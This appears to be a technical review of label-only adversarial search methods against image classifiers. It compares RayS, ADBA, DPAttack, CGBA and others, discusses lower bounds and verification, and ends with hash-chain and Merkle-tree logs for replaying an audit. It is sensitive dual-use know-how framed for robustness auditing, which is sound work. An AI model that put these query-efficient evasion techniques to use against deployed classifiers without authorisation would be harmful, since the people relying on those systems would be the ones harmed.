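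Both papers measure how quickly a method gets within the distance limit, not how close it would eventually get. ADBA and DPAttack stop as soon as they are within 0.05. At 5,000 queries, three methods tie at 100% success, and the success rate doesn't show which would end nearest to the starting image. To compare the methods by boundary distance, a searcher would have to run each one for its whole query budget and use the median distances.

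### The same method in two papers

RayS and ADBA succeeded on nearly every image in both ResNet-50 tests, so their median query counts allow a rough check on reproducibility. ADBA's median is less than half of RayS's in both tests, but the counts themselves differ widely. RayS's median is 721 queries in *ADBA* and 263 in the test by Liu and colleagues, while ADBA's is 332 and 102, respectively. HopSkipJump succeeded on 12.7% of images with 10,000 queries in *ADBA*, but on 21.0% with only 5,000 in the test by Liu and colleagues.

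The cause could be the choice of images, the code or the network itself, since researchers use several trained versions of ResNet-50. Even within *ADBA*, the method's mean on EfficientNet-B0 is 360.5 queries in one table and 428.3 in another, although the method makes no random choices. A difference between methods is therefore meaningful only if both figures come from the same table.

ADBA's advantage over RayS did not carry over when Liu and colleagues tested networks that had gone through adversarial training, in which developers show a network altered images and train it to keep their original labels. With 1,000 queries, ADBA succeeded on 45.0% of ImageNet pictures and RayS on 44.5%. On CIFAR-10, RayS led by 20.5% to 20.0%. Each difference amounts to one image out of 200.

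The best independent evidence comes from benchmarks that rerun other people's methods in one codebase. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) does this for 29 methods that send queries, some using labels and others scores, and for 30 that work offline on a substitute model. In 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, CISA ranked first among the label-only methods. The benchmark covers methods from 2017 to 2023, so it can't show how ADBA, DPAttack or GuidedRay compare.

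Zheng and colleagues found that inputs far from the boundary take more queries with many different methods, so a difference between two methods tested on different images may come from the images. Comparisons between networks also need caution. Zheng and colleagues describe ResNet-50 as easier to search than the transformer ViT-B/16, but in *ADBA* every method that succeeded on nearly all images needed more queries for ResNet-50 than for a related transformer, ViT-B/32.

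### Searching for one particular label

Yuan and colleagues studied a harder task, in which only one label, drawn at random for each image, counts as a success. They used 1,000 images from each of three collections. The results here are for CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-50 network and an L-infinity limit of 0.03. Tangent is another method based on estimated normals. The areas for the two methods marked with a dagger come from the paper, and the rest are calculated from the formula.

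| Method | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | 5,000 queries | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.9% | 3.6% | 8.0% | 0.03 |
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 31.8% | 51.8% | 0.25 |
| Tangent | 9.1% | 31.8% | 51.0% | 0.25 |
| Bounce † | 10.8% | 41.5% | 69.5% | 0.34 |
| RayS | 14.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% | 0.26 |
| GuidedRay † | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% | 0.55 |

RayS has a higher success share than HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries and trails it by 13 points at 5,000, yet the areas under their success curves are almost equal. Area is a reasonable summary when one curve lies above the other throughout. These curves cross, so the success share at the available query budget is a better basis for comparison.

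The ranking of the methods also depends on the images. On ImageNet, with a different network and a limit of 0.2, HopSkipJump succeeded on 35.5% of images after 5,000 queries, Bounce on 29.0%, and RayS on none. But RayS was the only method in this comparison that started without an example image of the required label, so its result doesn't show that it would fail at the ordinary task, where any new label counts as success.

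### The L2 norm

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (*Rewriting the Budget*, 2025) note that the first label-only method, Boundary Attack, initially took over 100,000 queries to find very small changes to ImageNet pictures. Later methods cut this by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. Researchers dispute how much of this gain comes from estimating normals. Reza and colleagues reject Maho and colleagues' case for skipping the estimate, because CGBA outperformed SurFree in their 2023 tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The comparison is relevant because the two methods differ mainly in how they choose the plane of the arc, but CGBA's developers ran it themselves.

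The more recent claims also come from the methods' own developers. Khine and colleagues report that, in searches for one particular label on ResNet-50, their compressed-space version of CGBA found changes six times smaller than the best competing methods. Liu and colleagues report that DPAttack leads under L2 as well. These results justify including both methods in a trial, but not choosing either without one.

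Rankings under the L-infinity norm are a poor guide to rankings under L2, and vice versa. Liu and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary along the starting directions of different methods. Under L-infinity, ADBA's starting direction and a direction of Gaussian noise were about equally good, with average distances of 0.354 and 0.363. Under L2, the boundary was more than twice as far away along ADBA's direction, at 114.9 against 49.4.

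### What else moves the figures

The starting direction can matter as much as the search that follows. Liu and colleagues ran ADBA's search on a vision transformer with 500 queries per image and changed only the starting direction. Its success rate was 52.5% from Gaussian noise, 75.5% from a vector of ones, and 77.0% from their own starting procedure. DPAttack's search reached 70.5%, 75.5% and 85.5% from the same three starts. It did no better than ADBA's search from the vector of ones because that vector has no pattern of signs for it to follow. At very small query budgets, differences between methods come mostly from their starting directions. DPAttack's main starting direction has a median radius of 0.069 on ResNet-50, which is already close to the limit of 0.05.

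Starting with more example pictures also gives a method an advantage. When Yuan and colleagues gave GuidedRay 30 ImageNet pictures with the required label instead of one, its success rate at 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4%. A fair comparison gives every method the same examples and counts the queries used to confirm the examples' labels.

Queries used for set-up are easy to leave out of a method's total. In the worked example of a single ray, the first bracket and its bisection took 20 queries, which is 40% of a budget of 50 but 0.2% of a budget of 10,000. Choosing DPAttack's block size takes about 15 queries per image on ordinary networks, so the version that chooses it for each image has no successes at a budget of 5. Another version succeeds on 20.5% of images at that budget, but it uses the block size that had the best average success in the tests. Its total omits the queries used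 to find that size, and the size was chosen using the same results that the table reports. A searcher who wants to fix the block size in advance should choose it on separate images.

The number of values in the input mainly affects methods that estimate normals. On a flat boundary, 1,000 probes give a cosine of 0.41 for a CIFAR-10 picture but only 0.065 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 49 times as many values. Matching the CIFAR-10 figure would take 49,000 probes. For a table with 30 features, 100 probes give 0.82. This is consistent with HopSkipJump's poor results on ImageNet at small budgets, but published tables can't isolate the effect of input size, because the number of labels, the network and usually the distance limit also change with the dataset. In the tests of Yuan and colleagues, Bounce's success fell from 69.5% on CIFAR-10 to 26.1% on CIFAR-100, which has pictures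 of the same size but ten times as many labels.

Adversarial training can change the figures more than any choice of method. With the same architecture, collection and distance limit, Yuan and colleagues found that it cut Bounce's success rate at 5,000 queries from 69.5% to 1.3% and GuidedRay's from 81.0% to 5.7%. If the closest flipped input to a picture lies beyond the limit, no search can succeed on that picture, so a low success rate can mean either a weak search or a robust network. A larger limit or the median distance is more informative for adversarially trained networks.

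A smaller tolerance adds steps to every bisection, which puts RayS at a greater disadvantage than ADBA, while a larger one inflates the reported distances. If the distance limit is 0.05, the error is at most 2% of the limit with a tolerance of 0.001, but can reach 20% with a tolerance of 0.01. A method may then fail on inputs even though it found a good direction for them.

### Total queries and flipped queries

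A query total doesn't show how many answers were flipped. This matters when one kind of answer has worse consequences than the other. In an authorised test of a medical system, for example, each flipped label might raise an alert that a member of staff has to close.

The growing phase produces exactly one flipped answer per ray, when it finds a bracket, while bisection can produce many. On the example ray with its label change at 1.703, doubling takes 9 queries, one of them flipped, and bisection takes 11, seven of them flipped, for a total of 20 queries and eight flipped answers. Fixed steps of 0.01 take 175 queries in all, but only four are flipped. Which procedure ranks better therefore depends on whether a searcher counts all queries or only the flipped ones.

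Salmani and colleagues note that existing label-only methods send about half of their queries to each side of the boundary. Testing each random direction once at the best radius so far is an exception. In the earlier example with 1,000 directions, only about 50 of the 1,090 queries would return a flipped label, because most directions fail the test. Logging the label of every query lets a reader count the queries on each side.

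### Choosing a method

The table gives a first choice for finding any flipped input near x₀, along with the evidence for it.

| Norm and input | Query budget | First choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, photographs | Below about 100 | DPAttack, choosing its block size within the budget | A lead of 32.5 points over ADBA at 50 queries, in its developers' test on 200 images |
| L-infinity, photographs | 200 to 5,000 | ADBA or DPAttack | ADBA beat RayS in two papers, and DPAttack's lead over ADBA is small from 200 queries on |
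| L2, small pictures such as CIFAR-10 | Thousands | CGBA | Its developers' tests, and the accuracy of normals estimated from 1,000 probes |
| L2, large photographs | Hundreds or thousands | CGBA, with SurFree as the alternative to try | Conflicting claims by the developers of the two methods |
| L-infinity, tens of features | Hundreds | RayS, down to single features | A calculation: 30 features need only 60 sign reversals |
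| L2, tens of features | Hundreds | HopSkipJump or CGBA | A calculation: 100 probes give a cosine of 0.82 for 30 features |

The recommendations for tabular data are the least certain, because they assume a nearly flat boundary and continuous features. RayS is a reasonable choice for adversarially trained networks under L-infinity. At 1,000 queries, it came within about 6 points of DPAttack on ImageNet and 2 points on CIFAR-10. It also measures the radius of every direction it keeps.

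Before using the full budget, a searcher should run the first choice and one alternative on perhaps 50 of the actual starting inputs, with the same tolerance and the same examples, and without stopping at a distance limit. The searcher should then use the method with the lower median distance at the planned budget. If the medians are close, both methods should be run again on the inputs where their distances differ most, since the smaller of the two distances is still an upper bound on the true distance.

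## Judging how close the result is to the true nearest point

A search returns the closest flipped input it has found, at some distance D from x₀. The distance to any flipped input is an upper bound on the boundary distance, whatever shape the boundary has, so the true distance is at most D. To know how much smaller it could be, the searcher also needs a lower bound, which is a distance within which every input has the starting label.

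### Why label queries alone give no lower bound

Suppose a searcher has sent N queries, including x₀, and claims from the answers that nothing flips within a distance e. However small e is, the claim could be false:

1. Pick a point p within e of x₀ that the searcher hasn't queried. One exists, because the searcher has queried only finitely many points.
2. Choose a distance r that is smaller than the distance from p to the nearest queried point.
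3. Build a second classifier that agrees with the first except within r of p, and that gives p a different label from x₀.
4. The second classifier returns the same answers to all N queries, yet it has a flipped input within e of x₀.

A neural network can contain such a region. Take any label j other than the starting label and add to its score

M · max(0, 1 − (|x₁ − p₁| + … + |xₙ − pₙ|)/r).

This term equals M at p and zero at every point whose L1 distance from p, the sum of the absolute changes, is at least r. If M is large enough, p gets label j. A network can compute this term with 2n + 1 ReLU units, a common type of unit that returns max(0, t) for an input t. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that is 6,145 extra units.

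Random queries don't avoid the problem. If a million separate small balls lie within e of x₀, a search with 1,000 queries can enter at most 1,000 of them, so there is at least one ball that the search has at most a 0.1% chance of entering. Ordinary training may be unlikely to produce an isolated region of another class in such a ball, but that is an assumption about the network that the labels don't confirm.

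The argument fails if there are only finitely many inputs, because the searcher can then query every input nearer than the one found. This can be practical for personal data. In the bail example, the closest change was five years and one prior arrest. If five years count as much as one arrest and the norm is L-infinity, only 33 profiles lie within that distance, including the starting one. For 8-bit images, an exhaustive search is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 picture has up to 6,144 neighbours that differ by one level in one colour value, and about 19 million that differ by one level in two. Querying them all would only show that the L2 boundary distance is at least 0.0068, whereas typical distances for a normally trained network are around 0.2.

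*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes an extreme case in which a classifier with yes-or-no features gives all but two inputs the same label. A searcher who knows which of the two is farther from the starting input can find the nearer one only by luck or by trying a large part of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, where n is the number of features. With 30 features, there are about a billion possible inputs.

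### What a flat boundary would allow

The searcher can get a lower bound on the distance by assuming something about the shape of the regions. For linear classifiers, whose boundary is flat, Lowd and Meek prove that a search can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the number of features. They measure distance with a weighted L1 norm, which multiplies the size of each feature's change by a set multiplier and adds the results. Their method finds a point next to the boundary and measures how far each feature has to move from there before the label changes. These distances give the classifier's relative weights for the features. The smallest change that reaches the boundary alters only the feature whose weight is largest relative to its multiplier.

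Measurements along single features also give the distance in other norms. Let rⱼ be the radius from x₀ when only feature j changes, in whichever direction flips the label. If the boundary is flat, the boundary distance is

- the smallest rⱼ under L1,
- 1/√(1/r₁² + … + 1/rₙ²) under L2,
- 1/(1/r₁ + … + 1/rₙ) under L-infinity.

In the earlier RayS example, the label changed when 3δ₁ + δ₂ − 4δ₃ + 2δ₄ reached 1. The radii along the four coordinate axes are 1/3, 1, 1/4 and 1/2, so the distance to the boundary is 0.25 in ℓ1, 0.18 in ℓ2 and 0.10 in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ distance matches the one for the best sign vector. These calculations assume a flat boundary, which the searcher can test by querying points just short of the predicted nearest point and just beyond it. An unexpected label at either point shows that the boundary isn't flat, but it may still be curved even if both labels are as expected.

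For linear classifiers with yes-or-no features, Lowd and Meek's method is guaranteed to change at most twice the minimum number of features needed to flip the label. It starts from an input with the flipped label, undoes every change that isn't needed to keep the label flipped, and replaces two changes with one whenever the label would stay flipped.

### What convex regions would allow

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies classifiers with two labels and assumes only that one of the two regions is convex.

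Suppose first that x₀'s own region is convex and the norm is L1. The points within a distance C of x₀ form a ball with 2n corners, each reached by changing a single feature by C. If every corner has the same label as x₀, convexity implies that the whole ball does, so C is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. If any corner has a different label, C is an upper bound.

Nelson and colleagues use this to search along all 2n lines at once. The method keeps a lower bound A and an upper bound B, and queries the corners at distance √(AB) until one flips. If one does, it drops the directions that it found unflipped at that distance, because they can't flip any closer to x₀. Each round halves the gap between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. To bring them within a factor of 1 + ε takes

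L = ⌈log₂( log(B/A) / log(1 + ε) )⌉ rounds,

and at most 2nL queries. With 30 features, a distance known to lie between 0.01 and 10, and an accuracy of 10%, L is 7 and the limit is 420 queries.

Another version bisects along one line for about √L steps before it tests the others. This reduces the total to the order of L + n√L, which helps when L is large, but in this example its worst-case formula gives 427 queries. Nelson and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least n or L queries in the worst case, whichever is larger, by constructing a second classifier that fits the same answers. If the searcher takes the 60 directions in random order, the one-query test at the best radius so far gives the same lower bound and would need only about 90 queries here on average.

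Convexity helps much less with the L2 distance. An L1 ball of radius C contains an L2 ball of radius only C/√n, so the corners leave the L2 bounds a factor of √n apart. Other choices of queries can't fully solve this. According to Nelson and colleagues, getting within a factor of 1 + ε under L2 takes at least

((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((n − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For 30 features and an accuracy of 10%, this is over 40 billion. For a CIFAR-10 picture, even a factor of two takes more than 10¹⁹¹.

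The problem is easier if the flipped region is the convex one, because a local minimum of the distance is then also the global minimum. For this case, Nelson and colleagues take a random walk through the flipped region, cut away the parts that are too far from x₀, and repeat. This works for all three norms with high probability and takes about n⁵ queries for n features, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is about 24 million queries for 30 features.

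Neural classifiers probably satisfy neither version of the assumption. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary curved both towards and away from the input at every boundary point they measured, so neither side is convex there. These theorems are therefore most useful for simple models, and for showing that the nearest boundary point under L2 can be hard to find even when the region is convex.

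A provider could instead disclose the margin m at x₀ and a limit G on how much the margin changes per unit of distance. The label then can't change within a distance m/G of x₀. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary point out that a network's weights give a limit on how fast its outputs can change. The searcher would have to trust the provider's figures, and m/G may be far too small to be useful.

### What random samples can show

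Suppose a searcher draws N inputs uniformly at random from the ball of radius R around x₀, and none of them is flipped. If a share p of the ball's volume is flipped, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). If p were 3/N or more, this probability would be at most e⁻³, or just under 5%. The searcher can therefore state with 95% confidence that the flipped share is below 3/N, which is 0.3% for 1,000 samples.

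The draws must be independent and uniform over the ball, and the searcher must fix N in advance. Unflipped points from a directed search don't count as such draws, because the search used earlier labels to choose them.

The boundary can be very close even when only a tiny share of points have flipped labels. For a CIFAR-10 picture, suppose the boundary is flat and a tenth of R away. Only about one point in 70 million is on the far side, for the same reason that random directions perform badly in many dimensions. The searcher would need over 200 million samples for a 95% chance of hitting a flipped one. If the searcher knows that the boundary is flat, 1,000 unflipped samples give a lower bound on its distance, but that bound is only about 5% of R.

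If the boundary can have any shape, sampling gives no lower bound on its distance from x₀. In 30 dimensions, a ball with a tenth of the sampled ball's radius has 10⁻³⁰ of its volume, and a ball that small in which the label flips can lie right next to x₀. The 3/N limit helps estimate how often random noise of the same kind would change the label, not how small a change could do so.

### The guarantee in Contract And Conquer

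The method in *Contract And Conquer* comes with a proof that it finds a flipped input within a fixed number of rounds. It relies on a surrogate, a network that the searcher trains to imitate the classifier's labels:

1. Query x₀ and the 299 closest pictures from a random set of 10,000, and train the surrogate on the answers.
2. Use the surrogate's gradients to find a candidate within an L-infinity distance δ of x₀ that the surrogate labels differently from x₀.
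3. Query the real classifier on this candidate. If its label is flipped there too, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the answer to the training data and shrink the search area around the candidate. The next step between candidates can then be at most t times as long as the last, with t = 0.99. Train the surrogate again and return to step 2.

The proof uses the fact that successive candidates get closer together. Suppose the surrogate's scores change by at most γ per unit of distance, and at every training point its top score exceeds the next highest by more than 2ε. Once two successive candidates are less than ε/γ apart, the surrogate must give both the same label. Since it labels the new candidate as flipped, it must also label the previous one as flipped. But the surrogate matches the real classifier on the previous candidate, so the search had already found a flipped input.

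This happens after about ln(γδ/ε)/ln(1/t) rounds. The tests in *Contract And Conquer* use δ = 0.125. If γ is 100 times ε, the formula gives about 250 rounds, but only 200 queries of a 500-query budget remain after the first training set.

The guarantee also requires step 2 to succeed in every round, so it doesn't establish that a flipped input exists within δ. If none exists, the real classifier returns the starting label for every candidate, the surrogate learns to do the same, and, by the argument above, step 2 must eventually fail. But a failure in step 2 doesn't prove that none exists, because the surrogate may be wrong or the gradient search too weak.

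When the method succeeds, the distance it finds is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest point. If queries remain, the method lowers δ and runs again, which can tighten the bound but doesn't show that the result is the nearest point. On 100 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, it reached an average L-infinity distance of 0.153, compared with 0.180 for GeoDA, a label-only method without such a guarantee. Both succeeded on every picture. The 0.153 average is larger than the stated δ of 0.125, so either the test used a different limit or scale, or the limit did not hold in practice.

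### Comparing searches with exact distances

With access to the weights, one can prove a lower bound on the distance to the boundary without assuming anything about the boundary's shape. In a network built from linear steps and ReLU units, each unit is either on or off, and the network is linear wherever these states stay the same. A complete verifier searches the combinations of states, ruling out many at a time. Given enough time, it either finds an input with a different label within a chosen distance or proves that there is none. Repeating the check while bisecting on the chosen distance narrows the upper and lower bounds on the distance to the boundary.

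Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each ReLU unit a variable that must be 0 or 1, unless they can show that the unit is always on or always off near x₀. This let them verify networks with over 100,000 units. For one handwritten-digit classifier, they found a misclassified input within an L-infinity distance of 0.1 for 4.38% of the test images, and proved that the others had none.

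Comparing the distance a search finds with the exact minimum distance shows how close the search came to that minimum. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) made this comparison in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, using a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units and an adversarially trained version of it. For each of ten images, they searched for the nearest input with each of the nine other labels, first with a gradient method and then with a verifier. The table covers only the searches for which the verifier finished.

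| Training and norm | Verifier finished | Mean distance, gradient search | Mean exact distance | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues draw no conclusion from the second row because it is based on only six searches. The averages in the other rows are encouraging, but some individual results were much worse. In many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter than the one the search found. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the reduction ranged from 21% to 47%, which at the upper end means the search had overstated the distance by a factor of 1.9. The gradient method had settled in a local minimum. Restarting it from random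 nearby points hardly helped, but a small step towards the true nearest point was enough to lead it there.

A label-only search on a large network will probably do worse than this. The gradient method used the weights, the network was tiny, and the searches that the verifier couldn't finish may have been the harder ones.

For larger networks, researchers often use incomplete verifiers, which replace the exact on-off behaviour with looser limits that are quicker to compute. Their lower bounds are valid but can be far too small. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares three such methods with a gradient search on ten images from each of two collections. Even the tightest method left a gap between its lower bound and the search result. Such a gap doesn't show whether the search stopped too far out or the lower bound is too small. Paiton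 and colleagues consider the exact problem infeasible for deep networks and describe their distances as empirical upper bounds.

A provider could run a verifier on its own model and publish the lower bound, but outsiders would need proof that the provider had used the right weights.

### Checks before reporting a distance

With labels alone, the simplest way to look for signs that D is too large is to restart the search. Suppose the first run ended at D and 20 new runs from independent random starts find nothing closer. The 3/N limit applies with starts in place of sampled points, so at 95% confidence, fewer than 15% of starts lead to a closer point. A closer point that very few starts reach may still exist, as Carlini and colleagues' experience suggests. Making the starts as different as possible helps, for example by starting one run for each of the other labels, at an input with that label.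 Even these runs can all miss a closer point, since Carlini and colleagues found that an image with a poor result for one label often had poor results for others.

A second method is most informative if it relies on different assumptions. HopSkipJump and CGBA both follow estimated normals, so they can get stuck at the same local minimum, and agreement between them is only weak evidence that they found the nearest point. RayS under L-infinity, or SurFree under L2, would be a better second method. If the second method finds a closer point for 10 of 50 inputs, the first method's results for the other 40 are doubtful too.

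Increasing the budget shows whether the search was still improving when it stopped. If doubling the number of queries shortens the distance by 10%, the original budget was too small. A smaller improvement doesn't show that the result is close to the true nearest point. When the search tries random directions from a CIFAR-10 picture with a flat boundary, each doubling beyond 1,000 directions shortens the distance by about 5% or less, even though the distance is still far too large.

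The most useful check is to run the whole search on an artificial classifier whose boundary distance the searcher can calculate. It should have the same number of inputs as the real one, and the search should use the same valid range, rounding, tolerance and budget. Three designs test different weaknesses:

- **A flat boundary.** Draw a list of weights w at random and change the label when w·(x − x₀) reaches m. The boundary distance is m divided by the L2 length of w under L2, and m divided by the sum of the absolute weights under L-infinity.
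- **A starting region shaped like a ball.** Give the ball a radius of 1 and place x₀ halfway between its centre and its edge. The L2 boundary distance is 0.5, while a typical random direction in many dimensions has a radius of 0.87.
- **A decoy.** Put a flat boundary at a distance of 1 and a small flipped ball at 0.5 in another direction. Making the ball smaller until the search misses it shows how large a nearby region has to be for the method to find it.

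In all three, the nearest point has to lie inside the valid range, or the calculated distance will be too small.

If an open network of a similar kind is available, the label-only search can be run on it and the result compared with that of a verifier or, if the network is too large for one, a gradient search. If the gradient search finds a flipped input at a distance of 0.2 and the label-only search stops at 0.3, the label-only result is at least 50% too high. Dividing the distance measured on the real model by 1.5 would not give a lower bound, though, because the search may do worse on that model than on the test network.

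## Writing a log that a third party can replay

A searcher who has run every check on a distance still can't prove to a reader that the search took place as described. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers to release their source code and the exact model they tested. A searcher who sees only labels has no model to release, but can publish a log of every query. A checker can use this log to replay the search without having the weights or sending any queries.

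There appears to be no published protocol for logging a label-only boundary search. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) is the closest work. It describes a system in which a company that fine-tunes a language model for a client seals a record of every training step, and an auditor then repeats some of the steps. The format below combines this idea with parts of other record systems, and adds the search settings, a check on each next step and a way of choosing the seed. The combination is untested.

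### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose a searcher reports that the closest flipped input found in 1,091 queries is at a distance of 1.703. A reader may take this to mean up to three things.

| Claim | What the checker needs | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This input is flipped and lies at this distance | x₀, the flipped input, its label, the norm and the model's version | The label may be false |
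| The searcher followed the stated procedure | The code, the seed, the settings and every query in order | The searcher may have invented the labels |
| The searcher left out nothing relevant | Evidence from outside the log, such as an earlier commitment or the provider's query count | The searcher may have used a second account or a copy of the model |

The distance needs the least evidence, because the distance to any input with a flipped label is an upper bound, however the searcher found that input. A statement such as "1,000 random directions gave nothing closer" also depends on the procedure. To present the result as typical of the method, the searcher has to show that no other runs gave different results.

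Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, separates the claims of an audit in a similar way and warns that passing the test for one claim doesn't establish another. A good record also doesn't guarantee a good measurement. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes two campaigns of language model queries that failed a scientific test fixed in advance, even though their execution records had no defects.

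### The header and the entries

The searcher writes a header before the first query. For the worked example of a single ray, it could contain:

```
starting input     hash of x0, in the exact form sent
model              the provider's name and version number
norm               L2
code               hash of the program and its list of libraries
seed               the number that generates the directions
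first step         0.01
growth factor      2
tolerance          0.001
largest distance   55.4
valid range        0 to 1, clipped, not rounded
query budget       2,000
```

A checker needs the largest distance and the valid range to rebuild clipped inputs and tell when a ray should end. The list of libraries is also easy to neglect. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites Samuel and Mietchen's attempt to rerun 10,388 published biomedical notebooks whose declared software could be installed. Only 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 reproduced the original result. Missing or unusable libraries were the most common cause of failure.

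Each query adds an entry with six fields: a counter, the direction's number, the step s, the hash of the input, the returned label and the hash of the previous entry. The searcher keeps the inputs in a separate file, which takes about 3.4 MB for 1,091 CIFAR-10 pictures with 8-bit pixels.

A boundary search should write to its log both before and after each query, with the time and the number of retries, so that a failed query is still recorded. This matters because the provider may count a query even if its answer was lost. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* logs its calls this way.

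### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always give the same hash, changing one character gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash identifies an input without revealing it, as long as nobody can guess the input. Guessing may be easy for a short personal record, since anyone can hash every plausible record and compare the results. Xia and colleagues add a random 256-bit number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it. The same precaution works for x₀ and the inputs derived from it if only the checker receives the salts.

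In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the one before it. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) compares the problem to keeping a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to alter the record unnoticed. If someone changes entry 8, its hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 9. Correcting entry 9 changes its hash too, so entry 10 needs correcting, and so on to the end. The hash of the last entry, called the head, therefore depends on the whole log.

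Once the searcher has published the head, a checker can detect any later change. Before that, the searcher can alter an entry and recompute the rest of the chain almost instantly. Haber and Stornetta recognised this weakness in their own scheme, where the only way left to cheat was to prepare an entire false chain.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a working log of this kind, with one line per event and a fixed word in place of the first entry's previous hash. A boundary search can put the header's hash there instead, which ties the entries to the settings. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) similarly starts its chain from a hash of the files under audit.

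These are some of the 21 entries for the worked example, including the query that gets the label of x₀. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

| Counter | Direction | Step | Input hash | Label | Previous entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | a81f | ship | 5d20 (header) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 37c2 | ship | 91af |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | e50b | ship | 0c7e |
| … | | | | | |
| 8 | 1 | 0.64 | 1d96 | ship | b3d4 |
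| 9 | 1 | 1.28 | c4f3 | ship | 48e1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.56 | 8a2d | plane | f629 |
| 11 | 1 | 1.92 | 60be | plane | 2ba0 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.6 | f917 | ship | d71c |
| … | | | | | |
| 21 | 1 | 1.703125 | 7b48 | plane | 6e95 |

The searcher and the checker have to write each entry in the same bytes, because 0.01 and 0.010 are the same number but have different hashes. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) solves this for hardware benchmarks by fixing the order of the fields and writing every number as the shortest decimal that converts back to the same stored value.

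### Merkle trees

To confirm that an entry belongs to a chain, a checker who holds only the head needs every later entry. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach estimate that this might take 800 MB for a random event in a log of 80 million events. Their tree-based prototype needs 3 KB for the same proof.

A Merkle tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, until only one is left. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the calculation is

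p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d), root = H(p, q).

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the searcher supplies the entry and the hashes d and p. The checker computes c from the entry, q from c and d, and the root from p and q, then compares this root with the published one. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. For the 50 million queries of Jiménez and Pujol's more precise algorithm, a proof needs at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

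*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, uses such trees for public logs of website certificates. It adds a 0 byte to the front of each entry and a 1 byte to the front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. The format also lets a checker confirm that a log has only grown. If the log above reaches eight entries, its new root is H(root, r), where r is the hash that covers entries 5 to 8. A checker who has the old root needs only r to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged.

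For a single search with 1,091 entries, the checker can read the whole chain. A tree is more useful for a study with many searches. An auditor who has tested 1,000 loan applicants can publish one root computed from the heads of all 1,000 logs. Each applicant can then use ten hashes to confirm that the study includes their log, without seeing anyone else's.

With either a chain or a tree, a searcher can keep two versions of a log and show them to different people. Laurie and colleagues warn of the same problem with certificate logs. Publishing the chain's head or the tree's root where every checker sees the same value prevents this, but only if the checkers look. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering can't be detected unless someone examines the log.

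### Replaying the search

The checker needs the log, x₀ and the code, and proceeds as follows:

1. Hash x₀ and the code and compare the results with the header. Hash the header and compare the result with the first entry.
2. Generate the directions from the seed.
3. Start the search program with the settings in the header, but make it read each label from the log instead of querying the classifier.
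4. At each entry, compare the direction and step that the program requests with the recorded ones. Rebuild the input, hash it and compare. Check the previous entry's hash as well.
5. At the end, confirm that the program stops where the log stops, within the query budget, and that the hash of the last entry equals the published head.

In the example, entries 9 and 10 record the starting label at 1.28 and a flipped label at 2.56. The program should therefore request the label at the midpoint, 1.92, next, and entry 11 records that request.

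*PeerReview* (2007) uses the same principle to find faulty machines in a network. It records the messages each machine sends and receives, then compares the machine's behaviour with that of a reference program. This works only if correct behaviour is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always lead to the same actions. A boundary search meets this condition if the seed fixes every random choice.

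Methods that average many probes can also be replayed. In HopSkipJump, changing one probe's label changes the estimated normal and therefore the next input, so its hash usually won't match the one in the log.

### Changed labels

Suppose the searcher changes the label at 0.64 from "ship" to "plane" to make the model look more fragile. If the searcher doesn't recompute the hashes, the checker finds a mismatch at entry 9. If the searcher recomputes them before publishing the head, the chain is valid again, but the logged steps no longer follow from the labels. With "plane" at 0.64, the program would next request 0.48, the midpoint between 0.32 and 0.64, but entry 9 contains 1.28.

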